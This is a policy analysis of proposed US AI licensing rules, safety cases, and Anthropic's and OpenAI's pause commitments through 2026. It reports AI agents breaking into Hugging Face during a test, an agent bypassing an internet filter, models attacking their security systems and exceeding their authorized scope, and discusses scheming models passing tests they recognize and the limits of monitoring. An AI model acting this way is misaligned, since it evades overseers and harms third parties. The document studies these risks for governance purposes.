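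These criteria concern what a system can do, so evidence that it behaves well would not help a developer whose model met them. Some existing models might already be close. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, a statement of OpenAI's policy, Lehane (2026) reports that AI agents can do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days, and that AI is already speeding up parts of new models' development. If the department read the definition broadly, it could ban a model that its licensing branch would otherwise have reviewed.

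The bill was still in committee in November. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes it as unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, and Trump, who opposes sweeping federal oversight, could veto it even after the Democrats take over. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Senate Democrats want comprehensive AI legislation early in the new Congress, but they had not agreed on its contents.

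Sanders has also proposed a moratorium on AI data centers. According to Gizmodo, it would last until Congress passed laws that, among other things, required government approval of AI systems before release. As with California's waste condition, no company could meet the condition for ending the moratorium by improving its own product.

### Bills that leave the burden on the government

Other federal proposals would let the government block a model without requiring every developer to seek approval first. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in June 2026, would require audits, safety assessments and incident reports for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic has shown lawmakers its own draft proposal, under which independent evaluators would examine developers and report imminent dangers to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

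| Proposal | What would stop a model | If nobody knows whether it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Lack of approval from the new department | The developer must wait |
| FRONTIER Act | An emergency order from the Commerce Secretary, who must find an "imminent catastrophic risk" | The developer may proceed |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge's order, which the Commerce Department must request | The developer may proceed |

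Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show that a model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. That risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, wrote on X that he found the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

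Uncertainty would favour developers under both proposals, so neither could produce a de facto moratorium of the kind that stopped modified crops. That could change as Congress negotiates. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that includes a power to block models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act. Her version would add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, but the reported changes do not include a licence.

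### Four arguments that a model is safe

A licensing agency would probably ask for a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, and makers of aircraft and railways have used versions of it since. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes what one might look like for advanced AI.

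In this scheme, the developer first describes the whole system it wants to deploy, including the people and ordinary software around the model. It lists the outcomes it must prevent, such as a model copying itself to an outside server, and justifies its assumptions about how people will use the system. It then has to show that the system's parts are unlikely to cause any of those outcomes, either individually or together.

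Most of an applicant's work would be showing that the AI itself will not cause a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues group the possible arguments under four headings: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference.

An *inability* argument claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if nobody restricted it. A team of experts works out how someone might use the model to do so, and designs simpler tasks that the model would have to master first. The developer then trains the model specifically on those tasks. If the model still fails, it probably lacks the ability, whatever its aims may be. (Without the extra training, failure could just mean that nobody had found the right way to ask.)

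The argument that a model is unable to do dangerous tasks is the easiest to check, and lawmakers have tried to base rules on it. A California bill in early 2024 called for developers to make a "positive safety determination" that ruled out hazardous capabilities. But the argument fails once a model can do the tasks. Anthropic could not have argued in April 2026 that Mythos was unable to find dangerous security flaws, because its own tests had shown that it could, and more testing would not have helped. A developer must then remove the ability or find another argument. If the law accepts only inability, no model capable enough to be dangerous can meet the requirement.

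In a *control* argument, the developer concedes that the model has dangerous abilities and relies on restrictions, such as monitoring its internet access. The developer assumes the worst about the model's aims and has experts look for ways around the restrictions. If they find none, the developer can argue that the model wouldn't either. This depends on the experts being at least as resourceful as the model and its users, which becomes harder to believe as models improve. In 2026, several AI agents escaped their developers' control. A regulator would have good reason to ask what had changed since, though those incidents don't show that control is impossible.

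If restrictions are not enough, the developer has to argue that the model is *trustworthy*, meaning that it could cause a catastrophe but will not. A licence would then require alignment evidence (evidence that the model will not pursue aims its developers and users did not intend).

*Deference* means relying on the judgment of other AI systems, much as a regulator relies on human experts. Clymer and colleagues expect this to become necessary when systems are too complicated for people to assess. The applicant would still have to prove trustworthiness, because somebody must first show that the AI advisers can be trusted.

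### Why passing tests may prove little

The obvious way to show that a model is trustworthy is to test it in many situations and see whether it behaves as intended. The developer must then argue that it will keep behaving that way in use, and that argument can fail for several reasons.

Some failures may be too rare for tests to catch. If a model misbehaves catastrophically on one input in a million, testers who try 100,000 inputs have a 90% chance of seeing no failures, but users who send a billion will set off about a thousand. Users also try things that testers didn't think of, and together they may put far more effort than testers do into getting around a model's safeguards.

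More tests could in principle solve both problems, but they do much less against *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims and behaves well while it waits for an opportunity. Such a system has a reason to pass any test it recognizes.

Suppose one model in five schemes, and harmless models pass a set of safety tests 99% of the time. If schemers can't tell the tests from real use and pass only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that a model is scheming from 20% to about 1.2%. But if schemers recognize the tests and pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 19%. Repeating the tests would then add almost nothing, since schemers that passed once would mostly pass again.

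Scheming also undermines the phased trials that work for medicines. An AI developer could start with a few supervised users and expand gradually, which isn't possible with germline editing. But a scheming model, unlike a drug, might behave well in an early trial in order to reach a later one.

Clymer and colleagues discuss two ways round this problem. A developer could show separately that its model is not faking good behavior. Or it could examine the model's internal workings for signs of whether the model represents its own actions as harmful, and rely on those rather than on its behavior in tests. In 2024 they thought either approach would probably need fundamental research advances. They also rated sixteen example arguments for practicality, strength and how well each would work for very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

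Developers have made some progress on reducing scheming itself. OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research trained models to reason about written safety rules, and reported that scheming fell from over 10% to under 1%. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites this as an example of reducing a risk that developers cannot eliminate. The result is encouraging, but the figures come from tests, and a model that had only become better at recognizing tests could produce a similar fall.

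Developers can also read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. If that reasoning includes a harmful plan, a monitor can catch it even when the final answer looks innocent. OpenAI introduced such monitoring for its Astra model, according to Lehane. But this works only while the reasoning is readable and reflects what drives the model's behavior. Feakins and colleagues warn that developers may adopt designs that perform better but whose reasoning is harder to follow.

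### How the permitted risk decides who passes

No developer can prove that a model will never scheme, so a rule would have to set a maximum acceptable risk. Clymer and colleagues use a 0.1% chance of catastrophe as an example. The choice of limit can affect whether an applicant passes as much as the evidence does.

This is easiest to see with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 3% chance of scheming means odds of about 1 to 32, and a 0.25% chance means odds of 1 to 399. To get from 3% to 0.25%, a developer needs evidence strong enough to divide the odds by about 12. The table gives the same calculation for other limits, and for a model that starts with a 20% chance of scheming.

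| Chance of scheming before the new evidence | To meet a 0.1% limit | To meet a 0.25% limit | To meet a 1% limit | To meet a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Divide the odds by 31 | By 12 | By 3 | Already met |
| 20% | Divide the odds by 250 | By 100 | By 25 | By 5 |

In the earlier example, passing the tests that schemers could not recognize divided the odds by about 20, while passing those they could recognize divided the odds by 1.04.

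Now suppose that a developer's control measures divide the odds of a catastrophe by ten. A model that started at a 3% risk ends up at about 0.3%, which passes a 1% limit but narrowly fails a 0.25% one. A model that started at 20% ends up at 2.4%, which passes only the 5% limit. The version of the rule could therefore determine whether a licence is routine or unobtainable for the same model and evidence.

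The calculation assumes that every scheming model causes a catastrophe unless something stops it, which is probably too pessimistic. It also leaves out theft and deliberate misuse, which would use up part of the permitted risk. Finally, it multiplies the effects of different pieces of evidence, which is valid only if they don't share a weakness. If the same model can recognize two sets of tests, for example, the second set adds little evidence to the first.

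The starting figure is the weakest part, because nobody can measure it. Two competent experts could start from 3% and 20%, agree about all the evidence a developer submitted, and still disagree about whether the developer had met a 1% limit. Officials, who fear a bad approval more than a bad refusal, would probably prefer the higher figure.

A strict limit can also exclude harmless models. If four of five models are safe and no test can tell which, each has a 20% chance of scheming, so even the 5% limit excludes the four safe models along with the unsafe one.

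Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the limit applies to each model, each company or the whole industry. Ten models that each just met a 0.25% limit would together carry a risk of about 2.5%, if the risks were independent. The same limit would therefore be much harder to meet for a whole company or industry than for each model.

### Whether developers could produce enough evidence

OpenAI said publicly in September 2026 that developers can do the necessary work, though perhaps not at full speed. Lehane writes that the company now requires an alignment evaluation before it deploys a model like Astra more widely among its staff. OpenAI wants national safety requirements and a shared standard for when development should slow or stop. It also plans to have AI systems do alignment research under human supervision, so that each generation helps make the next one safer.

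A company that already runs such evaluations could give the results to a regulator. But as Lehane acknowledges, the leading laboratories largely set their own rules, so passing an internal evaluation does not show that a model would satisfy anyone else. If AI systems do much of the alignment research, the developer would also have to show that those systems hadn't sabotaged it, which raises the difficulty with deference again.

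Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety assurance engineering, think safety cases could work for AI but that AI researchers are writing the wrong kind. Their main complaint is that most AI safety cases start too late. These cases examine a finished model shortly before release and argue that it is safe because testers have found nothing wrong. In other dangerous industries, engineers work on the case from the start of design until they retire the system. An aircraft is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout, and test flights are only part of the evidence.

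They warn that a safety case written at the end of development can turn into "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the developer already planned to do. They also find that the field has no agreed list of hazards. For example, it has not settled whether a model pursuing the wrong goal is itself a hazard or becomes one only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage. AI developers have no equivalent of the international standard that car makers can use for questions like this.

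They propose ordinary risk management as the remedy. A developer identifies each hazard, removes it if possible, and otherwise reduces the risk in stages and records what remains. Their example is a model that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons because its training data covers the relevant science. The developer cannot filter out all of that material, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

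A complete record of design decisions would make a better safety case, but it helps less with scheming, because it is only reassuring if somebody knows which decisions mattered. Aircraft engineers know a good deal about which design choices prevent crashes, but AI developers don't yet know how far their training methods encourage deception. Feakins and colleagues include this among the open questions they take from earlier work.

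Regulators could make the condition passable by borrowing from British safety law, which generally requires companies to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". A company may stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. An AI developer could meet that standard without proving that its model has any particular chance of scheming. American regulators took a similar approach with their 1971 heat limits for reactors.

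The principle is difficult to apply because it requires weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it might prevent. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear to be infinite. Almost any precaution would then be worth its cost, including not deploying the model. They offer the principle as a way to avoid that problem, but a regulator would still have to decide how much weight to give a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

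The two groups also disagree about how rigid the rules should be. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to publish guidelines for judging safety cases and turn them into fixed standards where possible. They also want outside experts to write a "risk case" against each model, so that officials hear both sides. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that fixed standards defeat the purpose of a safety case, which is to fit the argument to the system.

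A fixed standard, such as the EU's new criteria for edited plants, helps applicants by showing them when their evidence is sufficient. Under a flexible standard, officials decide that. They might accept an imperfect argument, as the Swedish government did for nuclear waste, or keep asking for another study, as the European Commission did for maize 1507.

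## AI developers' own promises to pause, 2023 to 2026

No American law makes a developer prove that an AI model is safe before building it, but several developers have promised to stop if they cannot keep a model safe. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organization that tests AI models. Nine of the policies set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

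In 2026 two of these companies faced their own conditions for pausing. Anthropic removed its main promise to pause before it could take effect. OpenAI halted some of its training, at first for a few weeks.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) modeled its policy on the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed its existing models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it made it substantially more likely that someone would deliberately cause a catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself without help. Each higher level required tighter security and stricter checks before release. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay new models "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures".

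Anthropic planned to stop short of each threshold. It would test a model every time its effective computing power (a measure that also counts better training methods) grew fourfold, and it aimed to set the warning sign a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that just missed the warning sign could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be below that level. If a model set off the warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. It could then write a better test and continue, or wait until it had the safeguards.

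Anthropic left level 4 undefined, but expected that higher levels might require positive evidence that a model was safe, which it called "generally not possible today". When it announced the policy, it said that meeting level 4 might require solving open research problems, such as showing from a model's internal workings that it was unlikely to do something catastrophic. Anthropic had therefore promised to wait, if necessary, for evidence that nobody knew how to produce. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

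In December 2023, OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Staff would score each model, with and without safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The company could release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that score was high or lower. Work to make a model safer could continue whatever its score.

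OpenAI also wanted "dependable evidence" that a model with critical abilities would not start tasks at that level of risk unless somebody explicitly told it to. A licence might demand similar evidence of alignment.

OpenAI and Anthropic both kept the decisions in-house. OpenAI's leaders would decide whether a model met the conditions, and its board could overrule them. An internal advisory group would make recommendations, treating a pause as the last resort, but could not block a decision. At Anthropic, the board had to approve any change to the policy.

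### Anthropic's first threshold

Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards to some models in May 2025, mainly to stop people with modest skills from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. It did not have to pause, because the safeguards were ready. In a later review, the company credited the policy with pushing staff to build better filters for dangerous requests (Anthropic, 2026). That is Anthropic's own assessment, but it is plausible, since engineers have good reason to finish a safeguard if a launch depends on it.

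Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, though it was never sure that its models had crossed the threshold. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were ambiguous. Such studies also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

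It had also been revising the conditions. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a list of past changes:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | The self-copying threshold became a "checkpoint" that led to more testing but no longer triggered stricter safeguards automatically. Anthropic dropped the fixed sixfold buffer. |
| March 2025 | Anthropic added a new weapons threshold but gave up its promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the one below. |
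| May 2025 | The level 3 security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. |

Anthropic made the last change in the same month that it put level 3 into effect. It said that the few employees who could steal a model did not add much to the risks it was guarding against. That may be right, but a utility building a reactor in the 1970s could not have adjusted a safety standard in the month it had to comply. Reactor builders mostly faced added requirements during construction, whereas Anthropic both tightened and loosened its own.

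### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still, in its own words, "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The company removed that pledge in the policy's third version (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

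Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which may be when a pause would matter most. The first promise also lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. For example, if Anthropic were six months ahead and the evidence took two years to produce, it could resume after about six months without it.

Anthropic's main argument was that one company cannot keep the world safe by pausing alone. If careful developers paused and others did not, it argued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

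Anthropic also thought it might be impossible for one company to meet the requirements of its higher levels alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have written easy requirements for levels 4 and 5, but said this would have defeated the purpose of the policy. It also cited the ambiguous thresholds, which made it hard to persuade others to act, and a political climate that had turned against regulation.

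In effect, Anthropic concluded that it had set itself a condition it could not meet. It changed the condition before any model was held up by it, and acknowledged that the competitive situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

The blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw this as a broken promise, and that some concluded no AI laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have warned the world that the company took those risks seriously. They doubt that a report admitting to high risk would have the same effect if the company released the model anyway.

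Anthropic's old pledge to pause was weaker than it looked, because since 2024 a footnote had allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They also report that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

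In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, without committing to it. It also redefined its threshold for automated AI research that month and again in July, saying the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress. A model does not cross it if AI's contribution only offsets a slowdown from other causes, leaving the overall pace unchanged.

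The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy still decide whether to go ahead, and also propose changes to the policy. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors' models being just as risky, the board and a trust that helps oversee the company must also approve it.

### How OpenAI's conditions had changed by 2026

In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) still described the score limits from its first policy. The second version, which METR quotes, replaced them with a requirement for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with High abilities needs these safeguards before release, and one with Critical abilities also needs them during development. The change gave OpenAI's leaders more room for judgment because they no longer had to bring a model down to a particular score.

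OpenAI made the definition of Critical cyber ability easier to meet. In 2023 a model could qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects". By 2026 it was enough to do this in many well-protected critical systems, so the strictest safeguards would apply earlier. (A model could also qualify under either version by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target.)

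### OpenAI's pauses in August 2026

During a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then gradually restored these abilities under tighter controls. It also paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

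A separate problem followed on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The table compares each step with the written policy.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | How this compares with its policy |
|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face attack | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release | An incident prompted the pause, not a capability score |
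| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements | Followed the rule on safeguards during development, although it was still adding some of them |
| 18 August | Kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold | Went further than the policy, by asking for more evidence of alignment |
| 28 August | Restarted that run | OpenAI judged that it had met its own new requirements |
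| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and its safeguards as sufficient for release | The current policy allows this. The 2023 one would have required a medium score with safeguards |
| 3 September | Began a release with restricted access to Astra's cyber abilities | The 2023 policy had suggested limiting access to trusted users as a possible safeguard |

OpenAI's 2023 policy included a hypothetical case in which staff forecast Critical cyber ability six months ahead. The company would then have stopped training the model until the safeguards were ready. With Astra, the model already existed when OpenAI reached its conclusion, after a few days of test results. It paused only the activities that fell short of its new requirements, though by 18 August these were still a significant number.

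To its credit, OpenAI acted before it was certain. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading laboratory committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. A White House official told Axios that the company informed the administration voluntarily.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the pause had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. The company's new monitoring system inspects a model's internal activity while the model works and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. If the system flags a likely serious breach, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

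On 19 August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given no date for restarting its largest run. The run restarted nine days later.

### The evidence behind the restart

OpenAI said on 18 August that it was holding back the run partly to gather "more evidence of alignment". When it explained the restart in *Path to Astra* (2026), it emphasized the new safety and security requirements for the training environment. Engineers can isolate computers and install monitoring in a few weeks, but showing that a model has no hidden aims could take much longer.

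OpenAI published some evidence about Astra's behavior. One test gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this 56% of the time, and Astra never did. In other tests, which used tricks to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other filters to catch the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra did not refuse.

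These improvements are large, but they cannot show whether a model behaves well because it recognizes the test. OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and decided that the results were good enough. It did not announce a pass mark in either statement, so outsiders could not tell what result would have kept the run on hold.

OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework at the same time, as models approached the top level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The changes it had announced mostly added requirements, so the rewrite was not obviously an attempt to let Astra through. But an applicant for a reactor licence could not have helped write the standard while its application was under review.

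### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. This halt was broader than the ones in August and came about three weeks after the company had restarted its largest run under new rules meant to prevent unauthorized internet access.

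OpenAI then shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI had praised the first Astra for staying within its scope. The decision is the best evidence that a company's own tests can stop a valuable product without a regulator.

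### How a legal licence would differ

The August pauses were short for some of the same reasons the Swedish nuclear halt was. The developer could do most of the missing work itself, and every week of delay cost it money. But OpenAI also decided when the work was enough, so the pauses do not show how long an independent regulator would have taken. Officials who expect to be blamed for a bad approval might have asked for another round of tests.

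Anthropic rewrote its policy when it found a condition impossible to meet, but a developer cannot rewrite a law. If the old pledge had been a licence condition, Anthropic would have had to wait at level 4, find the evidence or persuade lawmakers to change the wording. A national licence would also bind Anthropic's American competitors, which would remove much of its reason for refusing to stop alone. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should ideally decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

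The differences could be smaller in practice. A regulator might have to rely on developers' own tests, and developers would still have a reason to avoid finding that a model had crossed a threshold. A requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk would leave officials with as much discretion as OpenAI's leaders have now. Lawmakers can also give way, as New Jersey's did over nuclear waste, and they could cite foreign competition in an argument much like Anthropic's.

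California already has a weaker kind of legal requirement, SB 53, which makes large developers publish a safety framework and comply with it, but lets them write the framework themselves. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to serve as its framework under SB 53, and said that its Preparedness Framework included practices beyond what the law required. Anthropic also keeps its legal commitments in a separate document. A company could therefore break a promise to pause without breaking the law, if it had left that promise out of the document it wrote for the state.

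## Whether an AI licence nobody can obtain would stop development

If Congress passed a licence condition that no developer could meet, companies would have to wait, move abroad or get the law changed. In 2022 and 2023, writers on AI policy debated whether such a halt could last, mostly by looking at what had happened to other technologies.

### The argument over restraint

Matthijs Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how often societies hold back promising technologies. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they started or considered. Engineers never built Edward Teller's proposed bomb, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas points out that people remember dangerous weapons that were built more easily than projects that were abandoned.

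Maas's list shows that restraint happens, but not how often, because it leaves out the technologies that went ahead. Cost or political infighting ended many of the projects, and he attributes only a few cases to real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion. One of his examples resembles a licensing system in which nobody applies. For centuries the English did not pursue mechanized sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

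According to Maas, a technology was easier to restrain when it took a long time to develop and earned nothing before it was finished, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thinks these conditions are weaker or absent for AI, whose developers can sell each generation of models while they work on the next.

Jeffrey Heninger's *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (AI Impacts, 2023) is more optimistic about regulation. In his account, the United States went decades without building new nuclear plants because regulation made them uneconomical, and the rest of society carried on. The halt did not involve the war, economic collapse or police state that someone in 1978 might have expected. He thinks the same could happen to AI.

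Heninger was replying partly to Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett. Belrose feared that a global government strong enough to enforce a ban could become a permanent tyranny, and Barnett thought an indefinite pause would probably fail without "a worldwide police state". Heninger and Barnett were partly talking about different lengths of time. According to AI Impacts, Barnett accepted that ordinary regulation might stop AI research for 50 years, but thought a 1,000-year pause would need something more drastic. Most of Heninger's historical evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years.

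American reactors are a weaker precedent than Heninger suggests. Weak electricity demand and high costs caused much of the stall in construction, and utilities could burn coal or gas instead. He also argues that one country's regulation can slow an industry everywhere, because innovation depends on a few clusters of experts that are hard to rebuild elsewhere. As evidence, he says countries building reactors still use designs from before 1970. But those countries are still building reactors, and companies outside Europe kept developing gene-edited crops while Europe's rules delayed them there. Losing a leading country probably slows a technology more often than it stops it.

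*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) argues that nuclear weapons are a better comparison for advanced AI than nuclear power, because AI could bring enormous wealth and a military advantage. Arms control slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. The paper also cites England's bans on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers, which were meant to keep its industrial technology at home. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers, and England eventually repealed the bans.

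England was trying to stop others from copying existing machines. Heninger argues that preventing an invention is much easier than stopping its spread, and a licence that prevented anyone from training a model would leave no model to steal. But developers have already published many of their methods, and foreign companies could build on those. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation could delay AI's economic effects, but doubt that it could do so for several decades.

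In his essay on the older cases, also for AI Impacts, Rick Korzekwa points out that the danger from nuclear waste grows roughly in proportion to the number of reactors, while a single powerful AI system might be enough to threaten the whole world. A rule that prevents nine reactors in ten therefore removes most of the danger from waste, but a licensing rule could stop nearly all AI development and still fail to prevent a catastrophe.

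### One rule traced through its effects

Suppose Congress banned the release of any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power until a regulator had accepted proof that the model was aligned. If nobody could supply the proof, developers could still train such models but could not release them. If Congress also applied the rule to training, developers could not train them either.

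| Activity | Rule covers release only | Rule also covers training |
|---|---|---|
| Selling models released before the rule | Legal | Legal |
| Training and selling models below the threshold | Legal | Legal |
| Training a larger model | Legal | Forbidden |
| Using a new, larger model inside the company | Legal | Possible only if training finished before the rule |
| Selling a new, larger model | Forbidden | Forbidden |
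| Government and military projects | Depends on exemptions | Depends on exemptions |

A rule that required a licence only for release would not directly stop development. Companies could keep training larger models and using them internally, including for AI research. The rule also would not have prevented the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. But it would cut off income from new models, which might eventually leave companies unable to pay for training. Korzekwa was very uncertain how far limits on deployment would hold back dangerous AI, since developers might make a lot of progress with little deployment.

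As soon as it took effect, a rule that covered training would stop American companies from starting larger training runs. They could still improve the software around existing models and give those models more time to work on each problem. They might also be able to train them further, depending on how the law counted that training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) focuses on the first and usually largest stage of training, but says that governments may later have to control the other stages and the everyday running of models.

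Companies with large models already on sale would gain some protection from competitors. MON810 maize had a similar advantage in Europe, where farmers could keep planting it while regulators delayed approval of competing products. Some established AI developers might therefore oppose the halt less strongly than newcomers would.

A rule on training would also be circular, since a developer would have to show that a model was aligned before being allowed to train it. Belrose, in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), expected a pause to bring a "winter" in alignment research, with false ideas becoming accepted because researchers could not test them. That seems too pessimistic for this rule, as researchers could still study existing models and train smaller ones, but those might behave differently from the larger model the developer wanted to build.

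In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works for Anthropic but was writing for himself, proposes something closer to the phased trials used for medicines. Developers would have to meet safety standards at each new level of ability, and the rules would leave room for research on real AI systems. Regulators would need a realistic way to approve the next step. This would avoid much of the problem of needing approval to gather the evidence that approval requires, if regulators could learn enough about each level from the evidence gathered at the one before.

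### How better algorithms wear down a threshold

A threshold based on computing power weakens as researchers learn to get the same performance from less computing. Erdil and Besiroglu cite two estimates of how quickly this happened in image recognition. In one, the computing needed for a given level of performance halved every 9 months, and in the other, every 16 months. The table shows how long it would take at each rate, if it continued, before a model that starts above the threshold could be trained legally.

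| Computing needed when the rule begins | Time to fall below the threshold, halving every 9 months | Halving every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the threshold | 2.5 years | 4.4 years |
| 100 times | 5 years | 9 years |
| 1,000 times | 7.5 years | 13 years |

These times are very uncertain, because progress in image recognition may be a poor guide to other kinds of AI. Heninger also expects algorithms to improve much more slowly during a long pause, as money and talent move to other industries. But the companies that remained would have a strong reason to work on algorithms, because better ones would be the only legal way to build a more capable model.

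The regulator could keep lowering the threshold. At the faster rate, it would have to cut the threshold a hundredfold every five years to keep out models of the same ability. Each cut would bring smaller companies and university laboratories under the rule, and falling chip prices would make illegal training easier to afford and hide. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the human brain needs very little energy and data, so the requirements for human-level performance could in principle fall a very long way. Enforcement might then require the kind of surveillance that Belrose and Barnett feared, but it would not at the start, when training the most capable models still takes large data centers.

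### What the courts might do

A US president probably could not impose the licensing rule alone. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, explain that US courts now expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. They think the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for an earlier order on AI, would be a risky basis for restricting models because it is meant to secure supplies for national defense.

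Even if Congress authorised the rule, developers could argue that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or the output of an AI model counts as speech. Mark and Scher expect courts would give AI some protection but probably still allow a licensing system.

If courts did treat a licence as a restriction on speech, they could require the four safeguards that Mark and Scher list. The agency would need clear standards and would have to decide promptly, applicants could go to court, and the government would have to justify a refusal. It would then be hard for officials to leave applications pending for years, as European governments did with genetically modified crops. Having to justify a refusal is a bigger problem for this rule, which works by making the developer prove its case. A court might excuse the government from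 these safeguards if it decided that the rule was unrelated to the content of a model's output.

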